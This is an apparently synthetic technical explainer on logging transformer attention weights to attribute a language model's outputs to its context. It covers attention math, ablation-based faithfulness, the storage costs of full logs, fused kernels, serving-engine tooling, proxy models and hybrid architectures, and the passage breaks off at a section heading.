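# Logging attention weights to attribute a language model's decisions to its context

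## What an attention log records and what it is meant to show

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a type of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced. A transformer writes text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). For each token, an operation called attention gives every earlier token a weight between 0 and 1, which sets how much information flows from it to the current token. An attention log is a saved copy of those weights, or of sums of them, for the tokens that a model generated. The log is appealing because, when a model has given a wrong answer or called the wrong tool, the weights look like a record of what it relied on.

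In 2015, before the transformer, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio visualised the attention weights of a translation model and found that they often paired words that were translations of each other. Vaswani and colleagues later listed interpretability as a side benefit of attention, and noted that many parts of the mechanism seemed to follow the syntax and meaning of sentences. It is harder to settle whether the weights identify what drove an output, and doing so first requires defining "drove".

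### How a transformer writes a token

The software splits the text into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions, and a feed-forward network then processes every position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

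The heads of a layer work in parallel. The original model had eight per layer; 32 or more is common today. Each head has its own learned matrices, and from the vector at every position it computes three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. The match between the query of the current position and the key of another position fixes the weight. For a query *q* and keys *k*₁ to *k*ₙ, all of length *d*, the weight on token *i* is

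$$a_i = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}}\right)_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

The scores are divided by √*d* because dot products of vectors with more dimensions tend to be larger, and very large scores would make the model hard to train.

Suppose a head has *d* = 4, and the keys of three context tokens have dot products of 4, 2 and 0 with the current query. Dividing by √4 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The head multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds the results to get 0.665*v*₁ + 0.245*v*₂ + 0.090*v*₃. Multiplying that sum by another learned matrix gives the head's contribution to the current position.

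A head's weights always sum to 1, so the head must attend to something. Much of the weight often goes to attention sinks, which are tokens, such as the first one or a punctuation mark, that attract weight regardless of their meaning. Each weight also depends on the scores of the other tokens. If a fourth token with a score of 2 joins the three above, the first token's weight falls from 0.665 to 0.399, although its own match with the query does not change.

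Generation has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel, and in decode, it writes one token at a time. A mask stops every position from attending to later ones, so the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows. The software stores them in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache does not contain attention weights. Unless someone has requested a copy, the software discards the weights once a head has used them to compute its weighted sum.

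### The shape of the log

A full log is a table with four indices: layer, head, generated token and context token. Each cell holds one weight. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual of a widely used open-source library, describes this layout: one entry per generated token, within it one array per layer, and in each array the dimensions batch, heads, generated length and sequence length. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, every pair of a generated token and a context token has 1,024 cells. (Fused attention kernels, the fast GPU code that most serving systems use, never write the full table to memory, so a log means extra work.)

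A context index in this table stands for a position, not exactly a word, because from the second layer on, the vector at a position already contains information from other tokens. Bastings and Filippova (2020) made this a main objection in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. They argued that a weight reflects one point in the computation, while the path from input words to output runs through the whole computation.

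A reader can also easily pick the wrong row. At each position the model takes one token as input and predicts the next, so the weights that helped to choose a token are in the row for the position before it. For the first generated token, that is the row for the last token of the prompt. The row for a generated token itself holds weights that the model computed after choosing that token.

The later row can still be better for matching translated words with their source words. In *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that reading the attention weights one step later, when the translated word had become the input, cut the alignment error rate by 7.0 to 10.2 points on three language pairs. The gain depended on picking the right layer. With weights averaged over all layers, the later row had a higher error rate for German and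 English, 45.5 against 39.8. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) reports that earlier layers attended to the source of the input word and later layers to the source of the next word, which would explain this. But better word matching does not make the later row an explanation of the model's choice, because those weights did not exist when the model chose the token and cannot have caused the choice.

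### From a table to one score per source

Nobody can read a thousand cells per pair of tokens, so users of attention logs boil the table down to an attribution score, a number meant to express how much a source influenced a decision. A source is any part of the context that receives a score: a token, a sentence, a passage, a tool description. The decision is the span of generated tokens to be explained, such as a sentence or the name of a tool. The simplest score is average attention. For a source *s*, a decision *Y* of |*Y*| tokens, and a model with *L* layers of *H* heads,

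$$A(s) = \frac{1}{L\,H\,|Y|} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{t \in Y} \sum_{i \in s} a_{\ell,h,t,i}$$

where the row for *t* is the one that predicted *t*. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, aggregate this way, with a sum over the source's tokens and a mean over the decision's. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, took sums over both. That particular difference is harmless, because it rescales every score for a decision by the same factor.

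Other choices inside the formula do change the ranking, such as whether to sum or average the weights over a source's tokens. Neither is obviously right, because a sum favours long sources and a mean favours short ones. Suppose each token in a 100-token passage receives a weight of 0.002, and each token in a five-token sentence receives 0.02. The passage ranks first by sum, 0.2 to 0.1, but the sentence ranks first by mean, 0.02 to 0.002.

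Averaging over heads can hide how each head's weights relate to the decision. If a second head has scores of 0, 1 and 2 for the three tokens of the example, its weights are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. The average of the two heads is 0.378, 0.245 and 0.378, which is nearly flat even though each head clearly favors one token. Averaging over layers can cause the same problem. In the translation models of Chen and colleagues, the ordinary reading of the weights had an error of 28.1 for German and English when it used one well-chosen layer, and 39.8 when it used the average of all layers.

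The result also depends on which tokens are chosen as the decision tokens. If only one token in a dozen-token sentence is in question, such as a year, averaging over the whole sentence dilutes its signal with the other eleven. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) measured this dilution for a different signal, the change in a model's predictions when the context is absent, which it used to tell claims that came from the context from claims that came from the model's memory. The signal scored an average of 0.79 at the disputed token, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a comparable signal scored 0.67 over the whole sentence. Attention weights may behave differently, but averaging them over a sentence also mixes the disputed token's weights with those of the other tokens.

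### Influence as the effect of removal

To judge any of these scores one needs a standard, and the usual standard is ablation. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes from an interpretability research group, gives the procedure. Run the model on the full input and note the probability of the output. Remove or mask one token, run the model again, and subtract the new probability from the old. Researchers mostly use logarithms, and they remove larger units than tokens. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) the score of a context unit *c*ᵢ is

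$$s_i = \log p(Y \mid C) - \log p(Y \mid C \setminus c_i)$$

with the user's question present in both terms. The output *Y* stays fixed throughout. The model does not write a new answer; it only computes how probable the old one would have been. If removing a sentence lowers that probability from 0.8 to 0.1, the sentence scores ln 8, or about 2.08. If the probability stays at 0.8, the sentence scores zero.

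Removal can mean deleting the text, as in *ContextCite*, or masking it so that no head in any layer can attend to it, as in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. In both papers, a source is influential if removing it would substantially change the probability of what the model wrote. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) still uses this standard. It aims to estimate the effect of removing each source on its own, and studies how few model calls are enough to do so.

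People use attention weights for attribution because the weights come from the run that produced the answer, so no extra runs are needed. Removing sources one at a time takes a run of the model for each source, and the Wikipedia articles in one of the *ContextCite* test sets had 166 sentences on average and up to 872. The ContextCite method needs far fewer runs. It removes random subsets of sources, using as few as 32 subsets, and fits a linear model that predicts the output's probability from which sources are present. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution scores. This still takes at least 32 extra runs per answer.

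### Faithful, plausible and supported

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince humans, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. An attribution can be plausible without being faithful. They argue that human judges cannot grade faithfulness, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

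They illustrate the danger with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, since the highlights look sensible exactly when the answer is good, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model works. The same danger applies to attention logs, because a heat map over the right paragraph is persuasive at a glance.

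Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since a counterexample exists for practically any method. It is more useful to measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task. Ablation is one way to do this, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

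Evidential support differs from causal influence. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds sources that caused it. They applied the second kind to training data, and *ContextCite* extended the distinction to the context. If a model misreads a sentence and states something false as a result, the sentence caused the statement, but nothing supports it. Conversely, a model can answer from memory and cite a passage that supports the answer but did not cause it.

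Models also cite passages they did not use, and this is common enough to matter. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Abbas and colleagues got lower figures with other models and a different test. They replaced a value in the retrieved passages, typically a year, with a false one and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original value, it had answered from memory. Across six models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test. The rate depended on the size of the edit. In the four models with at least three billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation. An automatic check of whether the passages supported the claim did no better than chance at identifying the claims from memory.

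An attention log, if it works, is evidence of influence. It cannot certify that a statement is true or that the source backs it.

### Two measures of a good attribution

Most experiments on attribution in generated text use one or both of two measures. The top-*k* drop removes the *k* sources with the highest scores, all at once, and records how far the log-probability of the output falls:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(Y \mid C) - \log p(Y \mid C \text{ without the top } k)$$

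A larger drop means the method found sources that mattered more. For *k* = 1, no method can beat removing each source in turn and picking the one whose removal causes the largest drop.

Unlike the top-*k* drop, the linear datamodeling score tests the scores of all the sources, not just the highest. The experimenter removes random subsets of sources and records the actual probability of the output each time. The predicted value for each ablation is the sum of the scores of the sources that remain. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and actual values. It is 1 if the predictions put the ablations in the right order and 0 if the two rankings are uncorrelated.

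As an illustration, let the three weights from the worked example serve as attribution scores, with invented probabilities for four ablations:

| Tokens kept | Predicted (sum of scores) | Actual probability of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.910 | 0.60 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.755 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.335 | 0.05 |
| 3 only | 0.090 | 0.01 |

The scores put one neighbouring pair in the wrong order, which gives a correlation of 0.8. The correlation depends only on order, so attention weights need not be on the same scale as probabilities.

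Average attention has a mixed record on these measures. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on question answering and news summaries, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. It came close to their own ablation-based method with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini, so an attention log that works for one model may not work for another.

### Where ablation itself misleads

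If two passages state the same fact and either is enough for the answer, removing one changes nothing. Each therefore gets an attribution score of zero, although removing both would lower the answer's score by some large amount *D*. Removing random subsets of the sources reduces this problem. If each source is absent half the time, the first passage makes a difference only when the second is missing, and a plain linear fit gives each of them *D*/2. With five copies, each gets only *D*/16. When an answer needs two passages together, removing either one causes the full drop, so each is over-credited with all of it.

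There may be no correct way to divide credit for a decision among the parts of the context. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) describe a walker who asks the way to a café. Person A says to turn left, B repeats it, C says to turn right, and the walker turns left. They would credit A and give B almost nothing, since B added no information. But their proposed score counts only information that the rest of the context does not contain, and they prove that exact duplicates both receive zero, so A would get no credit either.

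The model's memory may contain another copy of a fact stated in the context. Removing the passage may then have little effect, whether the model used the passage or its memory. When Abbas and colleagues tested removal scores on their claims, scores from removing single passages only weakly distinguished claims drawn from memory from those drawn from context, at 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. ContextCite reached 0.51 on the one model they tried it on. They attribute these results to removal measuring how much a passage adds to a claim's likelihood rather than where the claim came from.

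Bastings and Filippova note that removing text may lower a probability because the input no longer resembles the training data, not because anything important is missing. Removal sometimes also changes the meaning of what is left. *ContextCite* gives the example of a text in which John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. "He" refers to Charlie in the full text, but to John if the sentence about Charlie is removed. Bau Lab's notes describe replacing tokens with plausible alternatives instead of removing them. The input then reads more naturally, but the score depends on which alternatives the experimenter used.

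## What it costs to save or recompute the weights

An attention log grows with the length of the context and with the length of the text the model writes. For *L* layers of *H* heads, *n* context tokens, *T* generated tokens and 2 bytes per weight, its size in bytes is

$$2 \cdot L \cdot H \cdot n \cdot T$$

Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers of 32 heads. The 70-billion-parameter version has 80 layers of 64 heads. With 10,000 context tokens, or roughly 7,500 English words, the formula gives these sizes:

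| Weights in the log | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| One generated token | 20 MB | 102 MB |
| A 20-token tool call | 0.4 GB | 2 GB |
| A 500-token answer | 10 GB | 51 GB |
| The prompt's own table, from prefill | 205 GB | 1,024 GB |

The figures for generated text don't include the growth of the context as the model writes. Including it adds about 2.5% for 500 tokens. Almost half the cells in the prompt's table are zeros, because no token attends to later ones. Leaving out the zeros cuts the 8B model's 205 GB to about 102 GB, which is still more than the 80 GB of memory on an H100, a common data-centre GPU.

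The 8B model's key-value cache, by comparison, needs about 0.13 MB per token, or 1.3 GB for the whole context. The weights for one generated token take up as much room as the cache entries of 156 tokens. The cache is smaller partly because of grouped-query attention, which *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* (Pan and Li, 2025) describes as a way to save memory by letting several heads share keys and values. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads but only 8 sets of keys and values. Each head still has its own queries, and therefore its own weights, so the sharing shrinks the cache but not the log.

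### Which rows a method needs

Average attention needs only the rows that predicted the decision tokens. Methods that give each head its own coefficient, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do, need the same rows but must save them separately for each head. For a 20-token tool call on the 8B model, these rows take up 0.4 GB. The only row that can matter in the 205 GB table from prefill is the last one, which predicted the first generated token. A logger that starts recording at decode misses that row, which matters if the output begins with the name of a tool.

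Attention rollout does need the full table. It tries to account for indirect paths, where information moves from one context token to another and only then to the decision. O'Neill, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-based attribution*, write it as

$$A_{\text{eff}} = (I + A^{L})(I + A^{L-1}) \cdots (I + A^{1}) - I$$

where *A*^ℓ is the table of layer ℓ, averaged over heads, and the identity matrix *I* stands for the information that stays at its own position. A product of this kind uses the weights between every pair of context tokens in every layer. Averaging over heads first does bring the 8B model's table down from 205 GB to 6.4 GB. O'Neill and colleagues found the result of little use, because the scores converged on the same few pieces of the input.

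Some methods instead trace a decision back through text the model wrote earlier, such as its reasoning before a tool call. They need the decode rows for that text too. If the model wrote 500 tokens before a 20-token call, the log grows from 0.4 GB for the call alone to over 10 GB.

### How FlashAttention avoids the table

A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory on the chip. A simple attention program computes the score of every query against every key and writes the table of scores to main memory. It reads the table back to apply the softmax, writes out the weights, and reads those back to combine the value vectors. On long texts, moving these tables between the two memories takes much of the program's time.

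*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a fused kernel, a single GPU program that does all of this in blocks:

1. The kernel loads a block of queries into the fast memory.
2. It loads a block of keys and values and computes the scores between the two blocks.
3. For each query, it updates three running quantities: the largest score so far (*m*), the sum of exponentials (*Z*) and the unfinished weighted sum of value vectors (*o*).
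4. It discards the scores and repeats steps 2 and 3 with the next block of keys and values.
5. After the last block, it divides *o* by *Z* and writes the result to main memory.

The kernel subtracts the largest score before taking exponentials, to keep the numbers from overflowing. If a new block *B* raises the maximum from *m* to *m*′, the kernel rescales what it has accumulated:

$$Z' = e^{m-m'} Z + \sum_{i \in B} e^{s_i - m'}, \qquad o' = e^{m-m'} o + \sum_{i \in B} e^{s_i - m'} v_i$$

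The three tokens in the earlier example have scores of 2, 1 and 0. If the kernel reads tokens 2 and 3 first, the maximum is 1, *Z* is 1 + 0.368 = 1.368, and *o* is *v*₂ + 0.368*v*₃. Token 1 then raises the maximum to 2. The kernel multiplies *Z* and *o* by *e*⁻¹, or 0.368, and adds token 1's term to each, which gives *Z* = 1.503 and *o* = *v*₁ + 0.368*v*₂ + 0.135*v*₃. Dividing *o* by *Z* gives 0.665*v*₁ + 0.245*v*₂ + 0.090*v*₃, the same result as before.

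The result is exact, and *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. But the kernel never holds a finished weight that a logger could copy, because a weight is final only once *Z* is complete, and by then the kernel has discarded the scores of the earlier blocks.

The kernel can, however, return one extra number per query and head, the log-sum-exp, which equals *m* + ln *Z*. In the example it is 2 + ln 1.503, or 2.408. A token's weight is exp(score − log-sum-exp), so token 2, whose score is 1, has a weight of exp(1 − 2.408), or 0.245. Given the query and the log-sum-exp, a program can recompute the weights on one passage using only that passage's keys.

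Newer kernels compute the softmax differently. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), FlashAttention-4, written for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, approximates the exponential with polynomials and rescales less often. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) replace the running maximum with a fixed shift in most cases in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*. These kernels don't store the table either, and because of their approximations, weights recomputed with an ordinary exponential may differ slightly from the ones the model used.

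### What the software exposes

*Attention backends*, a page in Hugging Face's documentation for version 5 of the Transformers library, lists several interchangeable ways to compute attention. The basic one, "eager", builds the full matrix of attention weights in memory. The default is PyTorch's built-in attention function, and FlashAttention is another option. A fused kernel doesn't store the full matrix, so a user who wants the weights has to select eager. *Help me understand output_attentions & Whisper's attention mechanism options*, a question on Hugging Face's forum, describes this problem with the speech recognition model Whisper. Word-level timestamps required the attention weights, but the classes for both faster backends rejected the request as incompatible.

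With a long prompt, eager attention uses a lot of memory even if nobody saves the weights. One layer of the 8B model needs a 6.4 GB table for 10,000 tokens. If the user requests weights from the library's generation function, the function keeps every layer's table for the prompt, which takes the 205 GB given above.

The library lets users switch backends without reloading the model, so they can run all but the last prompt token through a fused backend, then switch to eager to process that last token and generate the answer. Each eager step computes only one row of weights per head, and the log includes the row that predicted the first answer token. Users can also register their own attention function, which may return weights alongside the output.

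vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, is more restrictive. According to its documentation, vLLM's attention layer stores the keys and values, performs attention and returns the output. The code of its FlashAttention backend shows that vLLM also requests the log-sum-exp when it splits a long context across GPUs, but it uses the number internally to merge the partial results. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, confirm that the engine gives no access to attention. Their plug-in, vLLM Hook, copies the queries and keys of chosen layers and recomputes the weights of chosen heads afterwards.

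SGLang, another serving engine, also offers a choice of kernels. For hybrid models such as Qwen 3.5, its *attention backend* documentation describes separate kernels for linear-attention layers, which have no ordinary attention weights to log. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes the ways to extract internal data from vLLM and SGLang as limited, and classifies attention scores and weights as inaccessible under fused kernels unless someone modifies the kernel.

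### Measured slowdowns

Yu and colleagues measured how much several tools slow a model down when they export internal data other than attention weights. The results are relevant because logged weights must also be copied from the GPU to the computer's main memory. In one test, Hugging Face models on an H100 answered 500 chat requests while each tool copied the hidden states (the vectors that pass from layer to layer) and the final scores over the vocabulary. The best existing method added 29% to the running time on average. Hugging Face's built-in option ran out of memory when it processed 64 requests at once.

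A second test copied seven kinds of data per layer, including queries, keys and values. PyTorch hooks, small functions that run whenever a part of the model does, added 47% on average. The researchers' own tool, DMI-Lib, added 3.6%. It copies the data to a reserved area of GPU memory, then moves it out in the background so the model can keep running.

In a live-serving test, the first token took 152 to 252 milliseconds with an earlier version of vLLM Hook and 12 to 34 without it. Later tokens took five to eight times as long with it. That version made the GPU wait for every copy and prevented the engine from using CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU operations that run with little CPU involvement. Version 1 builds the copying into those graphs. Ko and colleagues report that it slows decoding only slightly, but they give no figure.

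These tests understate the problem for attention weights. The hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B take about 0.26 MB per token at any context length, but the attention weights for one token over a 10,000-token context take 78 times as much. Without any logging, the 8B model wrote a token every 7 milliseconds in the live test. At that speed and context length, a full log produces 2.9 GB per second for each request. The link between an H100 and main memory carries at most about 64 GB per second in each direction, so about 22 simultaneous requests would fill it.

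### Smaller logs

Few uses of a log call for every weight. For the 8B model with 10,000 context tokens, the alternatives compare as follows:

| Saved data | Per generated token | 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 20 MB | 10 GB |
| One layer | 0.64 MB | 320 MB |
| One head | 0.02 MB | 10 MB |
| Sums for 50 sources, for every head | 0.10 MB | 51 MB |
| Queries, all layers | 0.26 MB | 131 MB, plus 688 MB of keys |
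| Token IDs only | 4 bytes | 42 KB, including the context |

Summing the weights by source loses little if the sources, such as 50 retrieved passages, are known in advance. A later analyst can still weight the heads differently, but can't redraw the boundaries between passages or look for a single important word within one.

An unmodified fused kernel can even compute the sums. A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so the program runs the kernel a second time with labels in place of the values. Each token's label is a list of zeros with a 1 in the position for its source. Suppose tokens 1 and 2 of the example belong to source A and token 3 to source B. The labels are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the kernel returns (0.910, 0.090), the total weight on each source. A value vector in the 8B model has 128 entries, enough for 128 sources per run. This method requires a second attention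 computation at every logged step.

Keeping only a few layers or heads takes even less storage, but you have to know which ones to keep. An example configuration for the vLLM Hook plug-in lists 41 heads from layers 6 to 19 of an IBM model and saves only the query of the last prompt token. The plug-in uses these heads to detect prompt injection, where text in the input contains instructions meant to hijack the model.

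Queries are compact because their size does not depend on the length of the context. Recomputing the weights from them also requires the keys, which take 655 MB for the 10,000 context tokens. For a long answer, saving the queries and keys takes about 0.8 GB, compared with 10 GB for the weights. For a 20-token tool call, saving the weights takes less space, at only 0.4 GB. The two options take the same space at about 32 generated tokens. If the key-value cache is still in memory when someone asks for an explanation, the program can read the keys from there and needs to save only the queries.

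### Replaying the text

The smallest log contains only the token IDs and the exact model version. If a decision needs explaining, the operator runs the prompt and answer through the model again as one long prompt. The model can process the tokens in parallel because it already has all of them. For 10,500 tokens, the 8B model needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations, which take roughly half a second on an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed. Generating the original 500-token answer took about 3.5 seconds, at 7 milliseconds per token.

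*Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) used this method to study agents that search for information over many steps. A modified vLLM processed each agent's complete record in a single pass and saved the queries and keys of every full-attention layer. Later tokens do not affect earlier queries and keys, so one pass was enough to compute the weights at each point where the agent began to reason.

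Standard vLLM can support a replay too. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, describes a feature, available since version 0.18, that exports the hidden states of selected layers. It covers only prompt tokens, which is enough because a replay puts everything in the prompt. The model's own matrices then turn the hidden states into queries and keys. The hidden states from four layers of an 8B model take up 268 MB for about 8,000 tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues computed the attention weights they needed from hidden states in less than half the time it takes to run the model once.

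Rounding can make the weights from a replay differ from the originals, because rounding errors depend on the order of operations, which differs between prefill and decode, between kernels and between batch sizes. Yu and colleagues found that copying the queries and keys of a small Qwen model slightly changed its output in the usual 16-bit format, because the copying kept the software from merging certain steps. In 32-bit format, the output was identical to the last bit. Schmitt-Ulms warns that small mismatches between the hidden states of the Transformers library and vLLM can cause bugs, which is a reason to replay in the engine that produced the original output. vLLM has a batch-invariant setting intended to stop other requests in a batch from affecting the result.

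These observations concern outputs and hidden states, not attention weights. The softmax limits the effect of a small error. If rounding shifts one score by 0.01, the weight on that token changes by at most about 1%. Errors this small could swap the ranks of two nearly tied sources, but should seldom displace a source that ranks first by a wide margin. They could also change the text if the model generated the answer again, but the replay prevents this by supplying the original tokens.

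Differences in setup between the original run and the replay are a greater danger. vLLM can store its key-value cache in 8-bit numbers, and a replay with a 16-bit cache would use different keys from the original run. A changed system prompt, a missing fine-tuning adapter or an updated model would also produce attention weights that don't match the original run. Saving the text instead of the token IDs is also risky, because tokenizing the text again does not always reproduce the model's original tokens.

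### One head beside an untouched kernel

A narrowly defined log can require few resources. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter for a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements for a robot arm. The filter changes movements that would hit an obstacle. It must not treat the object the robot is trying to reach as an obstacle, so it uses a single attention head to identify that object.

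To find the head, the researchers ran four trial episodes and recorded the weights of all heads. They scored each head by its average weight on the object the robot was supposed to approach, or on the destination once the robot was placing the object. Head 3 of layer 12 scored highest.

The model runs on a fused kernel, and running without it would have been too slow for live control, so hooks save the hidden states that enter the attention layers. After the model chooses its movements, the program recomputes the queries of the action tokens and the keys of the image tokens for the chosen layer. It then reapplies the position encoding, matches the shared keys to the query heads and takes the softmax. This takes 0.8 milliseconds per call to the model, and the call itself takes 243 milliseconds.

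The program takes the softmax over the image tokens alone, although the original head could also attend to other tokens. Each recomputed weight is therefore a share of the attention within the image. The weights rank the parts of the image correctly for any one action token, but do not show how much of the head's attention went to the image. An attention log of a document assistant would need that total to compare attention to the document with attention to the user's question. The total can be computed if the log-sum-exp or the remaining keys are also available.

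With the filter, the robot collided in 27% of episodes with moving obstacles, averaged over four groups of tasks, compared with 71% for a simpler filter that fixed the obstacle's position at the start. With stationary obstacles, it often did worse than the simpler filter. The head is a useful indicator of the robot's target. However, Park and colleagues did not test whether the robot's choice depended on the image regions with high weights, for instance by masking them, so the result does not establish that the weights are faithful.

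### Attribution on separate GPUs

The AI infrastructure company Baseten sells attention-based attribution as a service. In one use, a model turns the transcript of a consultation into a clinical note, and a doctor can click on a statement in the note to see the parts of the transcript it supposedly came from. O'Neill and colleagues at Baseten describe the system in a company blog post.

They estimate that storing all the weights of a 70B model with 80 layers would take 10 to 50 GB per request, depending on length. This fits the arithmetic above, where 500 tokens with a 10,000-token context came to 51 GB. Their GPUs run with almost no free memory, so storing that much would force them to serve fewer requests at a time. They also wanted attribution to add less than 100 milliseconds.

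Baseten therefore moved attribution to separate, smaller GPUs, where a second model processes the finished transcript and note. The system saves the weights of 10 to 15 layers instead of all 80. The company reports that this cuts memory use five- to eightfold and keeps a correlation above 0.9 with the full model's attention.

The meaning of that correlation depends on the reference. Doctors compared maps from different layers in blind tests, and the team looked for the layers that best matched the doctors' intuition. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B, it chose layers 38 to 56 and called their average the ground truth, though it conceded that the choice was "not entirely principled". It then compared maps from smaller models and smaller sets of layers with this average. The 14B and 7B models came quite close, and as few as one to three layers of the 32B model might be enough.

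These tests show that the maps look right to doctors and that maps needing fewer computing resources resemble the one needing more. Both results are evidence that the maps are plausible. O'Neill and colleagues do not report removing the highlighted passages to see whether the statement became less probable, so it remains unclear whether the maps are faithful. They do give a single synthetic example in which attention found a forehead injury that a comparison of text embeddings had missed, but it shows only that attention found the supporting sentence.

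The service is still useful for its most modest purpose, helping a doctor quickly find the relevant part of a transcript. O'Neill and colleagues also recommend using attention to check that an insurer's model relies only on the policy documents rather than its own knowledge. That use would need an ablation test first, because a model can attend to a document and still answer from memory.

### Whose decision a proxy model explains

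A proxy model's attention weights record how the proxy processed text that another model wrote, not the computation that produced the decision. Baseten also applies its method to the output of closed models, whose attention weights only the developer can see, so outsiders can't compare the proxy's weights with the originals.

The two models are most likely to differ when something has gone wrong. Suppose the first model writes a dose of 50 mg from memory, and the transcript happens to mention 50 mg for a different drug. A proxy reading the note may put a high weight on that mention because it helps predict the number. The map reflects the proxy at best, so the doctor would see a highlighted source for a statement that the first model did not take from the transcript.

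A proxy from the same family is safer than an unrelated model, but the similarity of their attention has to be tested. Baseten was investigating whether a base model could serve as a proxy for its fine-tuned versions. It expected their attention to be similar but had not yet confirmed this. The company uses the generating model itself, with essentially all its layers, for customers who need the original weights for regulatory reasons.

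Ablation can test a proxy's scores if the experimenter removes the sources from the input of the model that made the decision. Measuring the effect on the proxy would only show whether the proxy's attention explains the proxy's own output. If the developer of a closed model doesn't report the probability of a given text, the experimenter has to generate many new answers without the source and count how often the statement disappears.

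## Models in which part of the attention cannot be logged

The storage figures for Llama-3.1 assume that every layer gives every earlier token a weight. Many newer open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have layers that don't. Linear-attention layers replace the weights with a running summary of fixed size, and sparse-attention layers compute weights only for selected earlier tokens.

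Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* sorts 101 language models by attention design. Of these, 22 contain linear-attention or other recurrent layers, and 10 use a sparse attention scheme from DeepSeek, Qwen or MiniMax. Two models do both, so 30 of the 101 fall into at least one group. The collection goes back to GPT-2, so the share among recent releases is probably higher. Another 27 models have sliding-window layers, which give weight only to nearby tokens.

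Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, combines linear and sparse attention. In November 2026 it ranked first among open-weight models on Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on real users' sessions with AI agents, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 (2026). In its predecessor, 69 of the 93 layers use a linear method called Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) and the other 24 use softmax attention, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. K3.1 Pro keeps the 69 linear layers and makes the other 24 sparse, as Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

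Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a similar mix. SemiAnalysis lists 48 layers in a repeating pattern of three linear layers and one sparse layer. The Next Web (2026) describes this as the architecture on which Alibaba plans to build Qwen4. DeepSeek-V3.2 has no linear layers but uses sparse attention throughout. An ordinary log would cover the following layers:

| Model | Weights for all earlier tokens | Weights for selected tokens only | No weights |
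|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 24 of 93 layers (26%) | none | 69 layers |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | none | 24 of 93 layers (26%) | 69 layers |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | none | 12 of 48 layers (25%) | 36 layers |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | none | all layers | none |

A quarter of the layers may have more or less than a quarter of the influence. Raschka notes that full-attention layers give a hybrid model access to individual earlier tokens, so much of the retrieval of a particular fact may happen in those layers. But linear layers can retrieve facts too. In Moonshot's synthetic tests, KDA perfectly recalled the value paired with a given key in texts of up to 2,048 tokens.

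Kimi K3's configuration, which SemiAnalysis quotes, puts full attention in every fourth layer from 4 to 92, and in layer 93. The first three layers use linear attention, so they have already mixed earlier text into the vector at each position before the model computes its first loggable weight.

### A running state instead of a table

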